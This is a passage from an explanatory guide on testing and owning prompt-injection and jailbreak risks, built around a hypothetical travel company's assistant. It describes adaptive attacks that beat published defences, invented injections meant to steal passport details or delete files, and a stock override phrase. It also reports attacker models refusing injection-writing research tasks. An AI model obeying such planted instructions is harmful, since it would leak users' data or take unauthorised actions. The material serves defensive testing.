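CaMeL is harder to find in products. Google has published the research code, and Nikolaou and colleagues built on it, but this doesn't show that any company relies on the design. OpenAI doesn't mention a planner isolated from web pages in its account of Atlas, and it says the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees difficult. A browsing agent often has to read a page before it can decide what to click next, so its whole plan would be hard to write in advance. Meta presents its rule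 as a framework for developers and illustrates it with hypothetical agents, so it is unclear how far its own products follow the rule.

The travel company has a narrower range of tasks to handle than a general browser does. Its staff ask for email summaries, guest lists and booking changes, and the company can write a fixed plan for each. It could have a separate reader without tools summarize the emails, and use ordinary code to check the recipients of guest lists. A clerk would then have to handle unusual requests by hand.

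## Testing the two defences separately

Suppose the travel company attacks its assistant with 100 jailbreaks and 100 injected emails, and 20 jailbreaks and 2 emails succeed. It installs an update and repeats the test, and 2 jailbreaks and 12 emails succeed. The combined attack success rate has fallen from 11% to 7%, even though an injected email is now six times as likely to work. The combined rate also depends on the mix of attacks. With 190 jailbreaks and 10 emails, the updated assistant's rate would be about 2.5%, without the assistant being any safer.

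### What each test has to measure

A jailbreak test asks whether forbidden content appeared, and whether it was detailed enough to be useful. An injection test asks whether the assistant did something that nobody with authority had requested, and whether it still finished the user's task. For case C, in which the hotel's email asked for passport details, there are four possible results:

| | The clerk gets her summary | The clerk gets no summary |
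|---|---|---|
| **Passport details go out** | A theft she may never notice | A theft, with a sign that something went wrong |
| **Nothing goes out** | The defence worked | The attack failed, but the clerk's work didn't get done |

A tester who counted only stolen passports would give full marks to an assistant that refused to open the mailbox, so a test should also count the ordinary tasks the assistant completes. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured this on AgentDojo's simulated accounts. An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of its ordinary tasks without an added defence and 39% with PIGuard, a detector that screens for injections.

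Software can check most injected actions by inspecting the simulated accounts afterwards to see whether an email was sent or money moved. Asking another model to judge the agent's response is less reliable, because an agent can say it will send an email and then not send it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to score attacks from the agent's first response, then compared those scores with the state of the accounts. GPT-5-mini caught every attack that worked, but only 29% of the attacks on GPT-5 that it marked as successful had worked.

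A jailbreak doesn't change an account that testers could inspect, so a person or a classifier has to grade the model's answer. Attackers can fool the classifiers used for grading, so Nasr and colleagues also checked the successful attacks by hand.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Many developers test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks, or against a general-purpose attack program with a small budget. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue that both kinds of test make weak defences look strong. They tested twelve published defences using attacks that could adapt to each one. Two were meant to stop jailbreaks, and the researchers tested the other ten against injections.

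| How the defence works | Jailbreak defences | Injection defences |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions or markers to the prompt | RPO: 98% | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: 95% or more |
| Trains the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers: 100% | StruQ: 100%; Meta SecAlign: 96% |
| Screens text with a separate detector | None tested | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: 90% or more; PIGuard: 71% |
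| Checks for an attack with a hidden test | None tested | MELON: 95%; Data Sentinel: bypassed in every case |

The percentages are success rates for adaptive attacks. They come from different benchmarks and models, so they don't rank the defences.

In all the attack methods, the attacker repeatedly proposes text, scores the result, and keeps and revises the most promising attempts. In the gradient method, a program uses the model's weights to calculate which tokens to change. In the reinforcement learning method, an attacker model trains against the defended system and gets rewards for progress. In the search method, a model rewrites the best earlier attempts, using up to 800 queries per scenario. In the fourth method, people attempt the attacks themselves.

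Meta SecAlign, an injection defence, is the version of SecAlign whose attack success rate rose from 5% to 96% in the results described earlier. Its developers had reported a rate of only 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. Successful searches took a median of 37 queries. Attacks using reinforcement learning got past Circuit Breakers, a jailbreak defence, on every request tested from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Most of the twelve defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

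A fixed test can also be too easy to show any difference between defences. AgentDojo's fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without an added defence, so every defence tested on that model would have appeared perfect. The search succeeded 75% of the time on undefended GPT-5 Mini. Spotlighting lowered that to 47%, while PromptGuard left it unchanged. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the success rate only from 100% to 99%, so a builder needs to test a defence with the model the product will use.

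To test human attacks, the researchers ran a competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text for an agent to find in a tool result, watched its reasoning and tool calls, and revised the text. They beat every challenge. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attacked, at least one person succeeded in every scenario and the program succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the program had one run. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%. Every challenge was an injection, so the competition does not show how well people would do against the two jailbreak defences.

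A defence that can be beaten can still stop most attacks. Against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% succeeded with MELON. An attacker facing MELON would probably fail many times before succeeding, which gives the company a chance to notice. But these rates don't estimate how likely a first attempt is to succeed, because participants got higher scores for shorter attacks and so had a reason to keep resubmitting ones that already worked.

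Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. Their results show that someone can break these defences, but not that every attacker will make the effort. They also left out CaMeL and similar designs because the attacks would have failed in most of their scenarios. They recommend testing such designs on tasks in which the next step depends on the content, such as "do whatever the hotel asks".

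### How detectors perform on unfamiliar prompts

A company that installs a detector also has to decide how many harmless messages to block. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) trained several kinds of detector on 694 public prompts, a mixture of jailbreaks, injections and harmless text. They tested the detectors on more prompts from the same sources and on three other collections. The table shows the share of attacks that three of the detectors caught when allowed to block 1% of harmless prompts. RoBERTa and DeBERTa are small language models, and the word counter looks only at which words and word pairs appear.

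| Test prompts | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | Word counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same sources as the training data | 55% | 74% | 28% |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 44% | 34% | 11% |
| Injections and harmless prompts that look hostile | 11% | 35% | 23% |
| A larger injection benchmark | 10% | 10% | 4% |

If the travel company receives 2,000 honest emails a day, a 1% limit means blocking 20 of them. Judging by the bottom row, the company might still let through about nine injections in ten. The ranking also depends on the measure. On the injections mixed with hostile-looking harmless prompts, the word counter had the best overall balance of correct decisions, but DeBERTa caught more attacks at the 1% limit, though its result there varied widely between training runs.

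Akinrele and Gowda's results bear on Willison's claim that a detector trained on jailbreaks will miss injections aimed at a particular application. When they allowed 5% of harmless prompts to be blocked, RoBERTa caught 58% of the harmful requests but only 31% of the attacks in the larger injection benchmark. LLM Guard, a ready-made scanner designed for injections, caught 21% of the harmful requests and 33% of the attacks. Detectors therefore seem to specialise, but being designed for injections doesn't guarantee that a detector will catch them. LLM Guard caught only 0.3% of the injections that the researchers had mixed with hostile-looking harmless prompts.

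This tests Willison's claim only indirectly. RoBERTa's training data already included injections, so the experiment doesn't show what a detector trained only on jailbreaks would miss. The harmless prompts also differed between collections, which changes how strict a detector must be to stay within the limit. And the injections came from public collections, not from one company's email.

One attack that Nasr and colleagues got past the Protect AI detector, which LLM Guard also uses, illustrates his point better. The injected text told a calendar agent that company policy required it to log each rescheduled event by deleting a tracking file. This looks like a routine office instruction, and to catch it, a detector would need information showing that the company had no such policy. One example doesn't give a miss rate, but the travel company can measure its own. It could collect ordinary supplier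 emails, add requests like the hotel's to half of them, and count how many of those requests the detector finds.

### Attacks that benchmarks leave out

A test can also miss a kind of attack because nobody included it. Damianakis and Psounis sort injections by the part of the text that gets the model to comply, and find six mechanisms. The examples below are invented versions of the attack in case C, all written to obtain the same passport details.

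| What the attacker changes | How the hotel's email might do it |
|---|---|
| The instruction itself | Tells the assistant to drop the summary and send the details |
| The apparent source | Formats the request to look like part of the system prompt |
| How easily a filter can read it | Writes the request in Base64 |
| The reason to comply | Claims that the police need the details by noon |
| The situation or role | Asks the assistant to play the hotel's night clerk |
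| The form of the response | Tells the assistant to begin with "Details sent" and not to refuse |

Damianakis and Psounis found that widely used agent benchmarks leave parts of this range untested. Participants in LLMail-Inject, a public competition to attack an email assistant, favoured mechanisms that the benchmarks undersample. A builder can use the six rows as a checklist and count its test attacks under each. Attacks often combine several mechanisms, so some tests should too. The list leaves out images or sounds altered to mislead a model without containing a readable instruction, which matters if customers can upload photographs.

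A large collection of attacks can be an easy test. Only about 2% of the distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject and a second competition achieved their aim, so replaying all of them will probably produce a low success rate even against a weak defence.

Tests also need different attacks as models improve. Hofer and colleagues found that text posing as an urgent system order often worked on the first attempt against Qwen3-4B, a small open model. GPT-5 mostly ignored such orders and carried on with the user's task. The attacks that worked on GPT-5 resembled content that would normally appear in the task. One was a bill with the attacker's account in its payment instructions, and another was a calendar notice claiming that the agent had to delete a file before it could create an event. The travel company's tests should therefore include a believable hotel invoice with the wrong bank account.

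### Why the average success rate isn't enough

Hofer and colleagues paired ordinary tasks with malicious ones in AgentDojo to make 80 combinations, then used a program to search for injections against agents without added defences. Their best attack succeeded in 45% of trials on Qwen3-4B and 4.7% on GPT-5. But over four runs of the search, it produced an injection that worked at least once on 24 of the 80 GPT-5 combinations (30%). Another version, which tailored each injection to one task, had almost the same average, 4.5%, but worked on only about 14% of the combinations. The averages alone would make the two attacks look equivalent.

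The result also depends on the attacker model. When the researchers used GPT-5-mini instead of GPT-5 to write the best attack, the attack's success rate on GPT-5 fell from 4.7% to 0.4%. Safety-trained attacker models sometimes refused to help, and some wrote injections that told the target not to trust the injected text. A low success rate can therefore mean that the tester used a weak attacker model or one that did not cooperate.

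Testing a cheaper model in place of the real one is also risky. Strings of odd tokens that worked on Qwen3-4B succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but about 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models.

A builder choosing a newer model, such as GPT-5 (August 2025), will probably look for injection results in its system card. Akinrele and Gowda note that OpenAI's card for GPT-5 discusses injection in browsing, coding and tool use. A builder can apply a card's figure to its own product only after checking which tools the agent had, whether extra classifiers were running, and whether the attacker could revise failed attempts. The card should also make clear whether the figure counts attempts or tasks, since "about 5%" and "30%" described the same attack on GPT-5.

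### Repeated attempts and the rate on the web

Suppose a jailbreak against the travel assistant succeeds in 0.5% of independent attempts. The chance that it succeeds at least once in 200 attempts is

$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^{200} \approx 0.63$$

If the company bans accounts after 20 attempts, the chance falls to about 10% for each account, but someone with ten accounts again has a 63% chance. Real attempts are rarely independent, so these figures are only a rough guide.

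The same arithmetic shows how many attempts a test needs. Testers who try 200 times have a 37% chance of missing the weakness. They need about 600 attempts for a 95% chance of finding it.

For injection, it may seem natural to start with how common it is. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 injections. If each was on a different page, the rate is

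$$\frac{12{,}000}{1{,}200{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

An assistant that opens 2,000 pages a day would meet about seven injections a year. If it obeyed 5% of them, the company could expect one success every two or three years. This is a rough guess, even for web pages, because the assistant doesn't open pages at random, and an attacker interested in travel assistants would choose ferry and hotel sites. The rate is also changing. Google measured a 32% rise in malicious injections on the web between November 2025 and February 2026, according to the same survey.

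The web rate is almost useless for email. If the company receives 1,000 emails a day, that rate predicts one injection every 100 days. But a thief who wants passport details can look up the company's address and send 200 differently worded emails in an afternoon. If each has an independent 0.5% chance of working, the thief has the same 63% chance of success, regardless of how many web pages contain injections. Unlike a customer in the chat, the thief doesn't see the assistant's replies, but they can practise on the same model through their own account. The company should estimate how many emails a determined attacker could send and test at least that many.

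### A test plan for the travel company

The company should test the controls around the model separately from the model. To test the controls, testers can replace the model with a short script that always obeys the attacker. The script tries to email passport details to a stranger, issue a code for 80% off and refund a ticket to the wrong card. The discount system and the email policy are ordinary code, so they should stop the script every time, and any failure is a bug. Testers can then put the real model back and have an adaptive attacker look for harm that those controls don't cover, such as a false bank account in a summary.

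The numbers in this plan are examples, and a company with more to lose should choose stricter ones.

| | Jailbreak | Direct prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Target** | The customer chat with all its filters, and the model alone | The customer chat, its system prompt and its discount and booking tools | The email assistant and the web reader, connected to test copies of their tools |
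| **Attacker** | A customer who sees every reply and keeps rewording the request | A customer who claims to be staff and keeps changing the story | A stranger who knows the defences, can send 200 emails or alter a web page, and has practised on the same model |
| **Measure** | Usable forbidden answers; harmless requests refused | Discounts above 10%; other customers' bookings shown; honest requests completed | Unauthorised actions; false payment details in summaries; the clerk's tasks completed, with and without an attack |
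| **Pass criterion** | No usable answer in 600 varied attempts on each of the most dangerous subjects; at most 10 of 10,000 harmless requests refused | The tools reject every forbidden action, even from the obedient script; at least 95% of honest requests completed | The controls stop every forbidden action by the obedient script; no false payment details in 600 attempts; at most 5% fewer tasks completed than without the defence |
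| **Retest after** | A new model, classifier or system prompt, or a newly published jailbreak | A change to the prompt, the discount rules, a tool or the model | A new tool, data source, permission or model, or a newly published injection |

Case D, in which a ferry page contained the chemist story, belongs in both the jailbreak and the indirect injection tests. Testers should put the story in a page and record whether bomb-making instructions appear and whether the customer still gets the ferry times.

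An assistant could pass the jailbreak test with an attack success rate just under 0.5%, so the company still needs to monitor for repeated attempts. It should also repeat all the tests on a schedule, perhaps every three months, because a provider may change a model without announcing it. Each round needs some attacks that nobody used to tune the defence. Otherwise the company may learn only that its assistant resists the attacks it was tuned against.

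## Assigning an owner to each risk

Suppose the travel company's tests find that a customer can get bomb-making instructions from the chat, and that a stranger's email can make the assistant send out passport details. The company's engineers can deal with the email problem by changing what the assistant may look up. They can't retrain the model to refuse the bomb request, because another company trained it. A sensible rule is to assign each risk to whoever can change the part that failed.

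Without such a rule, a risk can end up with someone who can only send reminders, while the people who could fix it have no reason to try. But the person who can make a repair isn't always the right person to decide whether it is worth making. The travel company's engineers could cut the email assistant off from the booking system today, but the manager whose clerks use it knows what work that would stop. "Owner" therefore covers several jobs: deciding what to do, making the repair, informing the people affected, and accepting any remaining risk.

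### OWASP's division of the work

OWASP's 2025 entry on prompt injection comes close to this rule. It says application developers can reduce injection through the system prompt and input handling, whereas stopping jailbreaks depends on "ongoing updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms". The entry separates these defenses even though it defines jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection.

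The part about jailbreaks is mostly right. In case A, where a customer put the bomb request in a story about a chemist, only someone who can retrain the model can change what it learned to refuse. But "safety mechanisms" presumably include filters, and a builder can install those too. A filter that limited the chat to travel would probably have stopped case A without retraining.

The part about injection points builders to some of their weakest tools. In case B, a customer got the model to ignore a cap in the system prompt, and in case C, an input filter could easily have missed the hotel's routine-looking request. Limits in ordinary code would have worked better in both. OWASP gives more useful advice in its 2026 edition. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it tells builders to assume that the model's instruction boundary will eventually fail, and to limit what the model may do and what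 its outputs can reach. For agents with too much power, Respan reports, OWASP recommends keeping credentials in trusted code and having a fixed set of rules recheck each privileged call as it runs.

People also disagree about which part fails in an injection. An SC Media article calls injection "an input-validation failure, not a model vulnerability", which would make the builder the only owner of the risk. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), Ariel Fogel, a Pillar Security researcher and OWASP contributor, calls it an unsolved architectural problem because models cannot reliably enforce privileges. Fogel's account fits the evidence better, since adaptive attackers have beaten several filters that were meant to validate input.

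If he is right, the rule needs amending, because nobody can yet fully repair the part that failed. The builder should still own most of the injection risk, since it can limit the damage. The model developer can make injections less likely to work, but doesn't know that this assistant can access 5,000 passports.

### Why the kind of harm is a poor guide

Ben Naim (2026), in *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreak*, draws the line more sharply than OWASP does. An executive at ARMO, which sells software for monitoring agents, he assigns jailbreaks to the model vendor and injections to whoever builds and runs the application. His example gives a good practical reason for having separate owners. An agent reads a document that opens with role-play, then queries a customer table it has never touched before, and a classifier labels the incident ticket "jailbreak". The label would send the ticket to the people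 who tune filters and talk to the vendor, and possibly nobody would check which data had moved.

He offers two tests for such tickets. The first is whether the attacker would still need the attack against a model with no safety training, which is similar to the bare-model replay described earlier. The second is whether the harm lies in the text the model produced or in something the system did with it. If the system did nothing with the text, he concludes, the incident was a jailbreak and the vendor is responsible for it.

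That conclusion would send some injections to the wrong owner. An email might make the assistant report a false bank account in a summary, so that the clerk pays a thief. The assistant only produced text, but no trained refusal failed, so the vendor has none to repair. In case D, a stranger's web page made the assistant show a customer bomb-making instructions. This harm was also only text, so the vendor would get the ticket and the travel company might never fix its web reader. The same conclusion could also miss failures that the vendor should fix. If a user talks a coding agent into writing and running malicious software that its training should have made it refuse, the harm is an action, but the vendor still needs to repair the refusals.

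It is safer to assign the repair by which rule the assistant broke, then use the harm to work out who else needs to know. Ben Naim says jailbreaks create no obligations for the owner of the data. That may be true of a jailbreak that produces a bomb recipe, but a jailbreak can also get a model to reveal someone's personal details.

Ben Naim also points out that the standard catalogue of software weaknesses has an entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427, but none for jailbreaking. In his view, a company doesn't own a finding it can't file. But even without a catalogue entry, the travel company would still have a chat on its website that explains how to make bombs. Ben Naim partly accepts this. He says that when a public assistant's replies carry a company's brand, the company has to act because the vendor's fix may come too late.

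### What the published frameworks assign

Google's *Risks*, a page of its Secure AI Framework, applies nearly the same rule as this section. It assigns each risk to model creators (who train models), model consumers (who build applications with them), or both, depending on who can put the necessary controls in place. It assigns prompt injection to both. Google counts jailbreaks as a type of prompt injection, so the page doesn't assign them a separate owner. It lists "ignore your previous instructions" as a jailbreak, though by the definitions used here an attacker who writes that is usually attempting an injection.

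The map is more helpful about consequences, because it assigns "rogue actions", the unintended things an agent does through its tools, to model consumers alone. In case C, the two companies would therefore share responsibility for the model following the instructions in the hotel's email, but the travel company alone would be responsible for limiting what the assistant could send. The map is non-binding guidance and has no separate place for a company that buys a finished application, or for its users.

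The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, divides the work among more parties. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026), version 1.1 of its matrix has 247 control objectives in 18 areas. The matrix defines five roles: model provider, cloud service provider, application provider, AI customer and orchestrated service provider, which works in the layer connecting models to applications. The alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* make an application provider accountable for controls in the products it offers. The travel company would therefore be accountable for the controls in its chat, even though it rents the model.

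These roles show who should act at each layer, but a company still has to work out which layer each attack belongs to. *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs* (Rempe, 2025) lists the Alliance's measures against prompt injection, including stronger input checks, monitoring, simulated attacks and access control. The list doesn't mention jailbreaks or model training, so a company could complete every item and still have nobody responsible for getting the model's refusals fixed.

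The same thing can happen when a company copies its risks from a mapping between standards. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, links the separate MITRE ATLAS identifiers for prompt injection and jailbreaks to one threat. A bank that copied this mapping into its list of risks would have a single entry for both, probably with a single owner.

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard from ETSI, builds on the UK government's voluntary code of practice on AI cyber security. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard. The public-sector news service Wired-Gov reported that the UK would update its code to match.

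ETSI defines a Developer as anyone who creates or adapts an AI model or system. The company that trained the model and the travel company that built an assistant on it would both be Developers, although only the first can change the model's refusals. The travel company would also be a System Operator, because it runs the assistant, and a Data Custodian, because it controls the customer records. ETSI's standard lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that distinguish AI from ordinary software, but doesn't mention jailbreaks.

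Several of the ETSI standard's requirements suit injection well. Developers and System Operators must give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems. Developers must tell System Operators about any threat they find but can't resolve, and System Operators must tell End-users. Since OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre both doubt that anyone will fully solve prompt injection, a model supplier following the standard should tell the travel company how the model can still fail. The only duty ETSI gives End-users by name is to protect sensitive data. This seems right, because a clerk can be careful with passports but can't repair an assistant. A company has to follow the standard only if a law or contract requires it.

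The EU's AI Act is binding. ETSI notes that its Developers can be "providers" under the Act, and its System Operators can be "deployers", or providers too if they change the system. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be protected against people who exploit weaknesses to alter a system's outputs or how it is used. It mentions poisoned data and inputs designed to make a model err, but not prompt injection or jailbreaking by name. These duties don't apply yet, and a travel assistant probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

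Other parts of the Act already apply to general-purpose models. Their providers must give companies that build on them documentation of what the models can and can't do. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as a systemic risk, must also test them against attack, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice for such models, published in 2025, gives jailbreaking as an example of what their safety measures should withstand. Among these documents, the code comes closest to making the model developer responsible for jailbreaks. But it concerns severe, large-scale risks such as chemical and biological weapons, and the conventional bomb in case A might fall outside it.

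### Dividing the work inside a company

Few companies have published accounts of how they divide this work among their teams, and most of the available material is advice. An article from RSA Conference, which organises security events, suggests that an application provider should handle prompt filtering, input validation and abuse prevention, while an infrastructure team secures the deployment. Fogel recommends that safety and security teams respond to incidents together. Neither source shows how well such an arrangement works in practice.

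The proposed division below applies the rule about who can change what. In a small company, one person may do several of these jobs.

| Team | Work on jailbreaks | Work on prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Model safety | Owns the refusals and the classifiers that screen for forbidden content | Trains the model to rank instructions by source, and reports how often this fails |
| Product security | Tests the filters in each product | Owns the risk, and decides which data and tools may be combined |
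| Platform engineering | Keeps the logs and runs the filters | Sets permissions, enforces limits in ordinary code and restricts outgoing connections |
| Abuse monitoring | Looks for accounts that keep trying | Looks for blocked tool calls, and finds out whose text caused them |
| Legal | Checks whether the output broke a law or the model developer's terms | Decides whether the company must report a data breach |

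The abuse monitoring team should find out who wrote the text before it suspends anyone, since the person using the assistant in cases C and D was a victim.

The travel company has no model safety team because its supplier does that work. Someone at the company still has to send the supplier examples of jailbreaks, ask what it has done about them, and decide what to do in the meantime. Otherwise, everyone may assume that jailbreaks are the supplier's problem, and nobody may notice that the supplier hasn't fixed them.

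Even a company with all five teams can leave an incident only partly fixed. The model safety team might treat case D as a bad answer and strengthen the refusals, while product security closes its ticket because no data moved. The web reader would then keep following instructions on strangers' pages. One person should coordinate each incident and keep it open until both teams have finished their separate repairs.

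### Owners for the four cases

In the following table, the travel company builds and runs its own assistant on a rented model. The person who accepts the remaining risk should have the authority to switch the feature off.

| Case | Who decides | Who repairs | Who needs to know | Who accepts the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a customer's jailbreak | The model developer decides what the model should refuse; the company's chat manager decides which subjects the chat covers | The developer's model safety team; the company's engineers, if they add a travel filter | The model developer | The chat manager |
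| B: a customer's claim to be from head office | The head of sales | The engineers who run the discount system | The finance team, which has to honour or cancel the code | The head of sales |
| C: the hotel's email | The manager of the email assistant and the executive responsible for customer data | The engineers who set the assistant's permissions | The legal team at once; regulators and customers where the law requires it; the hotel; the model developer | The executive responsible for customer data |
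| D: the ferry page carrying a jailbreak | The model developer for refusals; the chat manager for the web reader | The developer's model safety team; the engineers who run the web reader | The model developer, the customer and the ferry company | The chat manager |

The last column lists only people at the travel company. The model developer has to accept the risk that its model will sometimes give forbidden content to anyone who uses it, but the developer can't judge whether this chat should stay open. If the developer looks at case A and decides not to change the model, the chat manager still has to choose between adding a filter, changing supplier, closing the chat and accepting the risk.

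In case B, the model developer has little to do, since it never promised to enforce this company's discount cap. The head of sales owns the risk because the cap is a business rule and the head of sales can say how much a violation costs. The engineers can build the limit, but they shouldn't have to guess whether a bereaved customer may have a 15% discount.

In case C, the legal team needs to know about the theft before the engineers finish investigating. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company normally has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Replaying the attack to find which line of the email caused the theft could take longer. The company may also have to tell the customers. The executive can accept the risk that a future injection will work, but this doesn't remove any legal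 duty to report a breach that has already happened.

If a software firm had built the assistant and sold it to the travel company, the engineers in the table would mostly work for that firm. The travel company would still choose which mailboxes and records to connect, so it would have decisions to make about case C. But it couldn't rewrite the web reader, and in case D it would depend on two suppliers who might blame each other.

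### Model developers also train against injection

A model developer may reasonably object to leaving prompt injection to application builders, because developers already train models to follow a system prompt over instructions in a web page. Google lists adversarial training and testing, which covers this kind of work, as something both model creators and model consumers can do. One improvement to a model can also protect thousands of applications, including those whose builders have done nothing about injection.

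But the two companies control different parts of the risk. The thief in the earlier example, who sent 200 emails with a 0.5% chance each, had about a 63% chance of at least one success. If better training cut the success rate to 0.1%, the thief's chance would fall to

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{200} \approx 0.18$$

With one successful email, the thief could still get all 5,000 passports. If the travel company instead limited each session to one customer's booking, the thief would still have the 63% chance of success but would get only about one passport per success. With both measures, the chance would fall to 18%, and each success would still yield only about one passport.

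Separate owners still help because each can make the improvement the other can't. The developer also has a duty to publish how often injections succeed against its model, and under what conditions, so builders don't mistake better training for a guarantee. Builders should send the developer injections that worked, after removing personal details, because the developer may never see the emails its customers receive.

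### Companies that build both the model and the application

OpenAI both trains the model behind its Atlas browser and builds the browser, so it is responsible for fixing failures in either the model's refusals or the browser. Ben Naim notes that customers can't make either repair in such arrangements. The company shouldn't make a customer with a complaint work out which of the two failed.

The distinction is still useful inside one company because the people who train the model to refuse harmful requests and the people who set browser permissions can't fix each other's problems. If one team owned both and measured only an overall success rate, it could improve the refusals and miss that injections had become more common. An advantage of having everything in one company is that engineers can train the model on attacks they find in the product, as OpenAI does with Atlas, without negotiating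 for logs or waiting for a supplier.

The shared duty belongs to whoever decides to release the product, who must judge the results for both attacks together. A model that sometimes follows instructions in web pages may be acceptable in a browser without access to accounts, but not in one that is logged in to a bank. Customers also have some control, because they choose which accounts to connect and can turn off a feature they don't trust.

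### Open weights without a supplier

The rule is hardest to apply when a company downloads a model's weights and runs them itself. The original developer may have moved on to other models, or may never have offered support. The company is allowed to change the model but may have nobody who knows how. If it finds the jailbreak in case A, there may be no team that will repair the model's refusals.

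ETSI's definitions put the responsibility on the company that uses the weights. As AI News points out, a financial firm that fine-tunes an open model to detect fraud is both a Developer and a System Operator. ETSI also requires a System Operator that uses a poorly documented or poorly secured model to justify the choice in writing, for example by showing that no other supplier existed. The company must assess the risks, add controls to reduce them and share the documentation with users. Under these requirements, a company that lacks the skill to retrain a model has to confront that before launch.

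Separate owners still help here, though both would work for the same company. The person responsible for jailbreaks could add a classifier, restrict the chat to travel, switch to another model or hire a specialist to train this one. The person responsible for injection could limit tools and permissions just as with a rented model, since those fixes don't change the weights. If neither the company nor anyone it can hire can make the refusals good enough, an executive has to decide whether to accept the risk or not use the model.

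The original developer keeps a smaller duty, mainly to document the model honestly and warn people about serious weaknesses it learns of later. ETSI also requires Developers to release cryptographic hashes (short codes computed from a file) for model components they share, so that a company can check that nobody has tampered with its copy. But the AI Act exempts providers of free, open-source models from some documentation duties unless the model poses a systemic risk, so a company should find out what documentation it will get before building on such a model.

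### What to settle in a contract

A buyer can make some of this guidance binding by writing it into a contract. The Cloud Security Alliance's matrix comes with a 320-item questionnaire that Virtualization Review says companies can use to assess suppliers. The questionnaire is a useful start, but a supplier could truthfully answer that it tests for prompt injection while meaning only jailbreaks typed into a chat. The contract should therefore name jailbreaks, direct injection and indirect injection separately.

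The travel company should settle these questions with its model supplier, and with the application's builder if that is a different company:

- Which of the three attacks does each supplier defend against, and which repairs does it promise to make?
- What tests has it run on this model and application, could the attackers adapt, and will it share the results?
- Which weaknesses does it know about and have no fix for?
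- How much notice will it give before changing the model, a classifier or the system prompt, and can the buyer test the change first?
- How long can the buyer stay on the old version if the new one fails its tests?
- Who stores the full text that the model reads, for how long, and how quickly can the buyer get it after an incident?
- Who answers an urgent report, within how many hours, and who pays for notifying customers if data has leaked?
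- If one of the buyer's customers attempts a jailbreak, can the supplier suspend the buyer's whole account?
- What may the buyer do if the supplier can't or won't repair a serious fault?

The wording on notice of model changes should be exact. ETSI requires Developers to notify System Operators of security updates, but only recommends helping them evaluate model changes, for example through preview access and versioned connections. A buyer who relies on the standard alone may therefore be told of a model change without getting time to test it. A new model can be easier to jailbreak than the old one, which would weaken the buyer's product even though its own code hadn't changed.

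The notice period should give the buyer enough time to test a change and repair any problems it finds. If the travel company needs two weeks to test all three attacks and another for repairs, three days' notice won't help much. But waiting three weeks for an urgent fix would leave a known jailbreak open. The contract can require advance notice for planned changes and let the supplier make emergency fixes immediately, as long as it tells the buyer the same day what it changed. The buyer would then repeat its most important tests on the live model and could ask for the old version back if the fix had broken something worse.

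The question about suspended accounts matters because a supplier that can't tell travellers apart may cut everyone off to stop one attacker. The two companies could agree to give each traveller an anonymous identifier. They should also agree on how to treat users like the customer in case D, whose session contained a jailbreak that someone else wrote.

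## Handling reports and incidents

Companies often learn about failures from outsiders. The large AI companies run bug bounties, which pay people to report faults, and each programme's rules show which faults the company expects its security team to repair. The travel company may need to use these programmes to report a fault in its supplier's model, and it can borrow from them when it invites reports about its own assistant.

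### What the bug bounties accept

Google, OpenAI and Microsoft offer rewards for some prompt injections that harm another user, but none pays for an ordinary jailbreak through its public programme.

OpenAI comes closest to the distinction used here. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a safety bounty for abuse that may not qualify as a security vulnerability. It accepts third-party injections that make someone's agent leak sensitive information or do something harmful at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI sometimes runs private campaigns on particular harms. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to find one prompt that would make ChatGPT agent answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. OpenAI's safety and security teams pass reports to each other, so a researcher who picks the wrong programme doesn't have to start again.

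In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Google gives its reasons for excluding jailbreaks from its bug bounty. A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, and it is hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are duplicates, which matters because only the first reporter gets paid. These reasons explain why a bounty is awkward to run, but they don't show that jailbreaks are harmless. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, ask people to report harmful content through the feedback button in each product. The button also records the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need when they retrain the model.

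Reports differ on whether Google's AI bug bounty covers prompt injection. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections as out of scope. But according to heise's *AI bug bounty programme pays up to 30,000 US dollars per bug*, Google accepts injections that victims can't see and that change their accounts. Google probably excludes only injections that people type into their own sessions.

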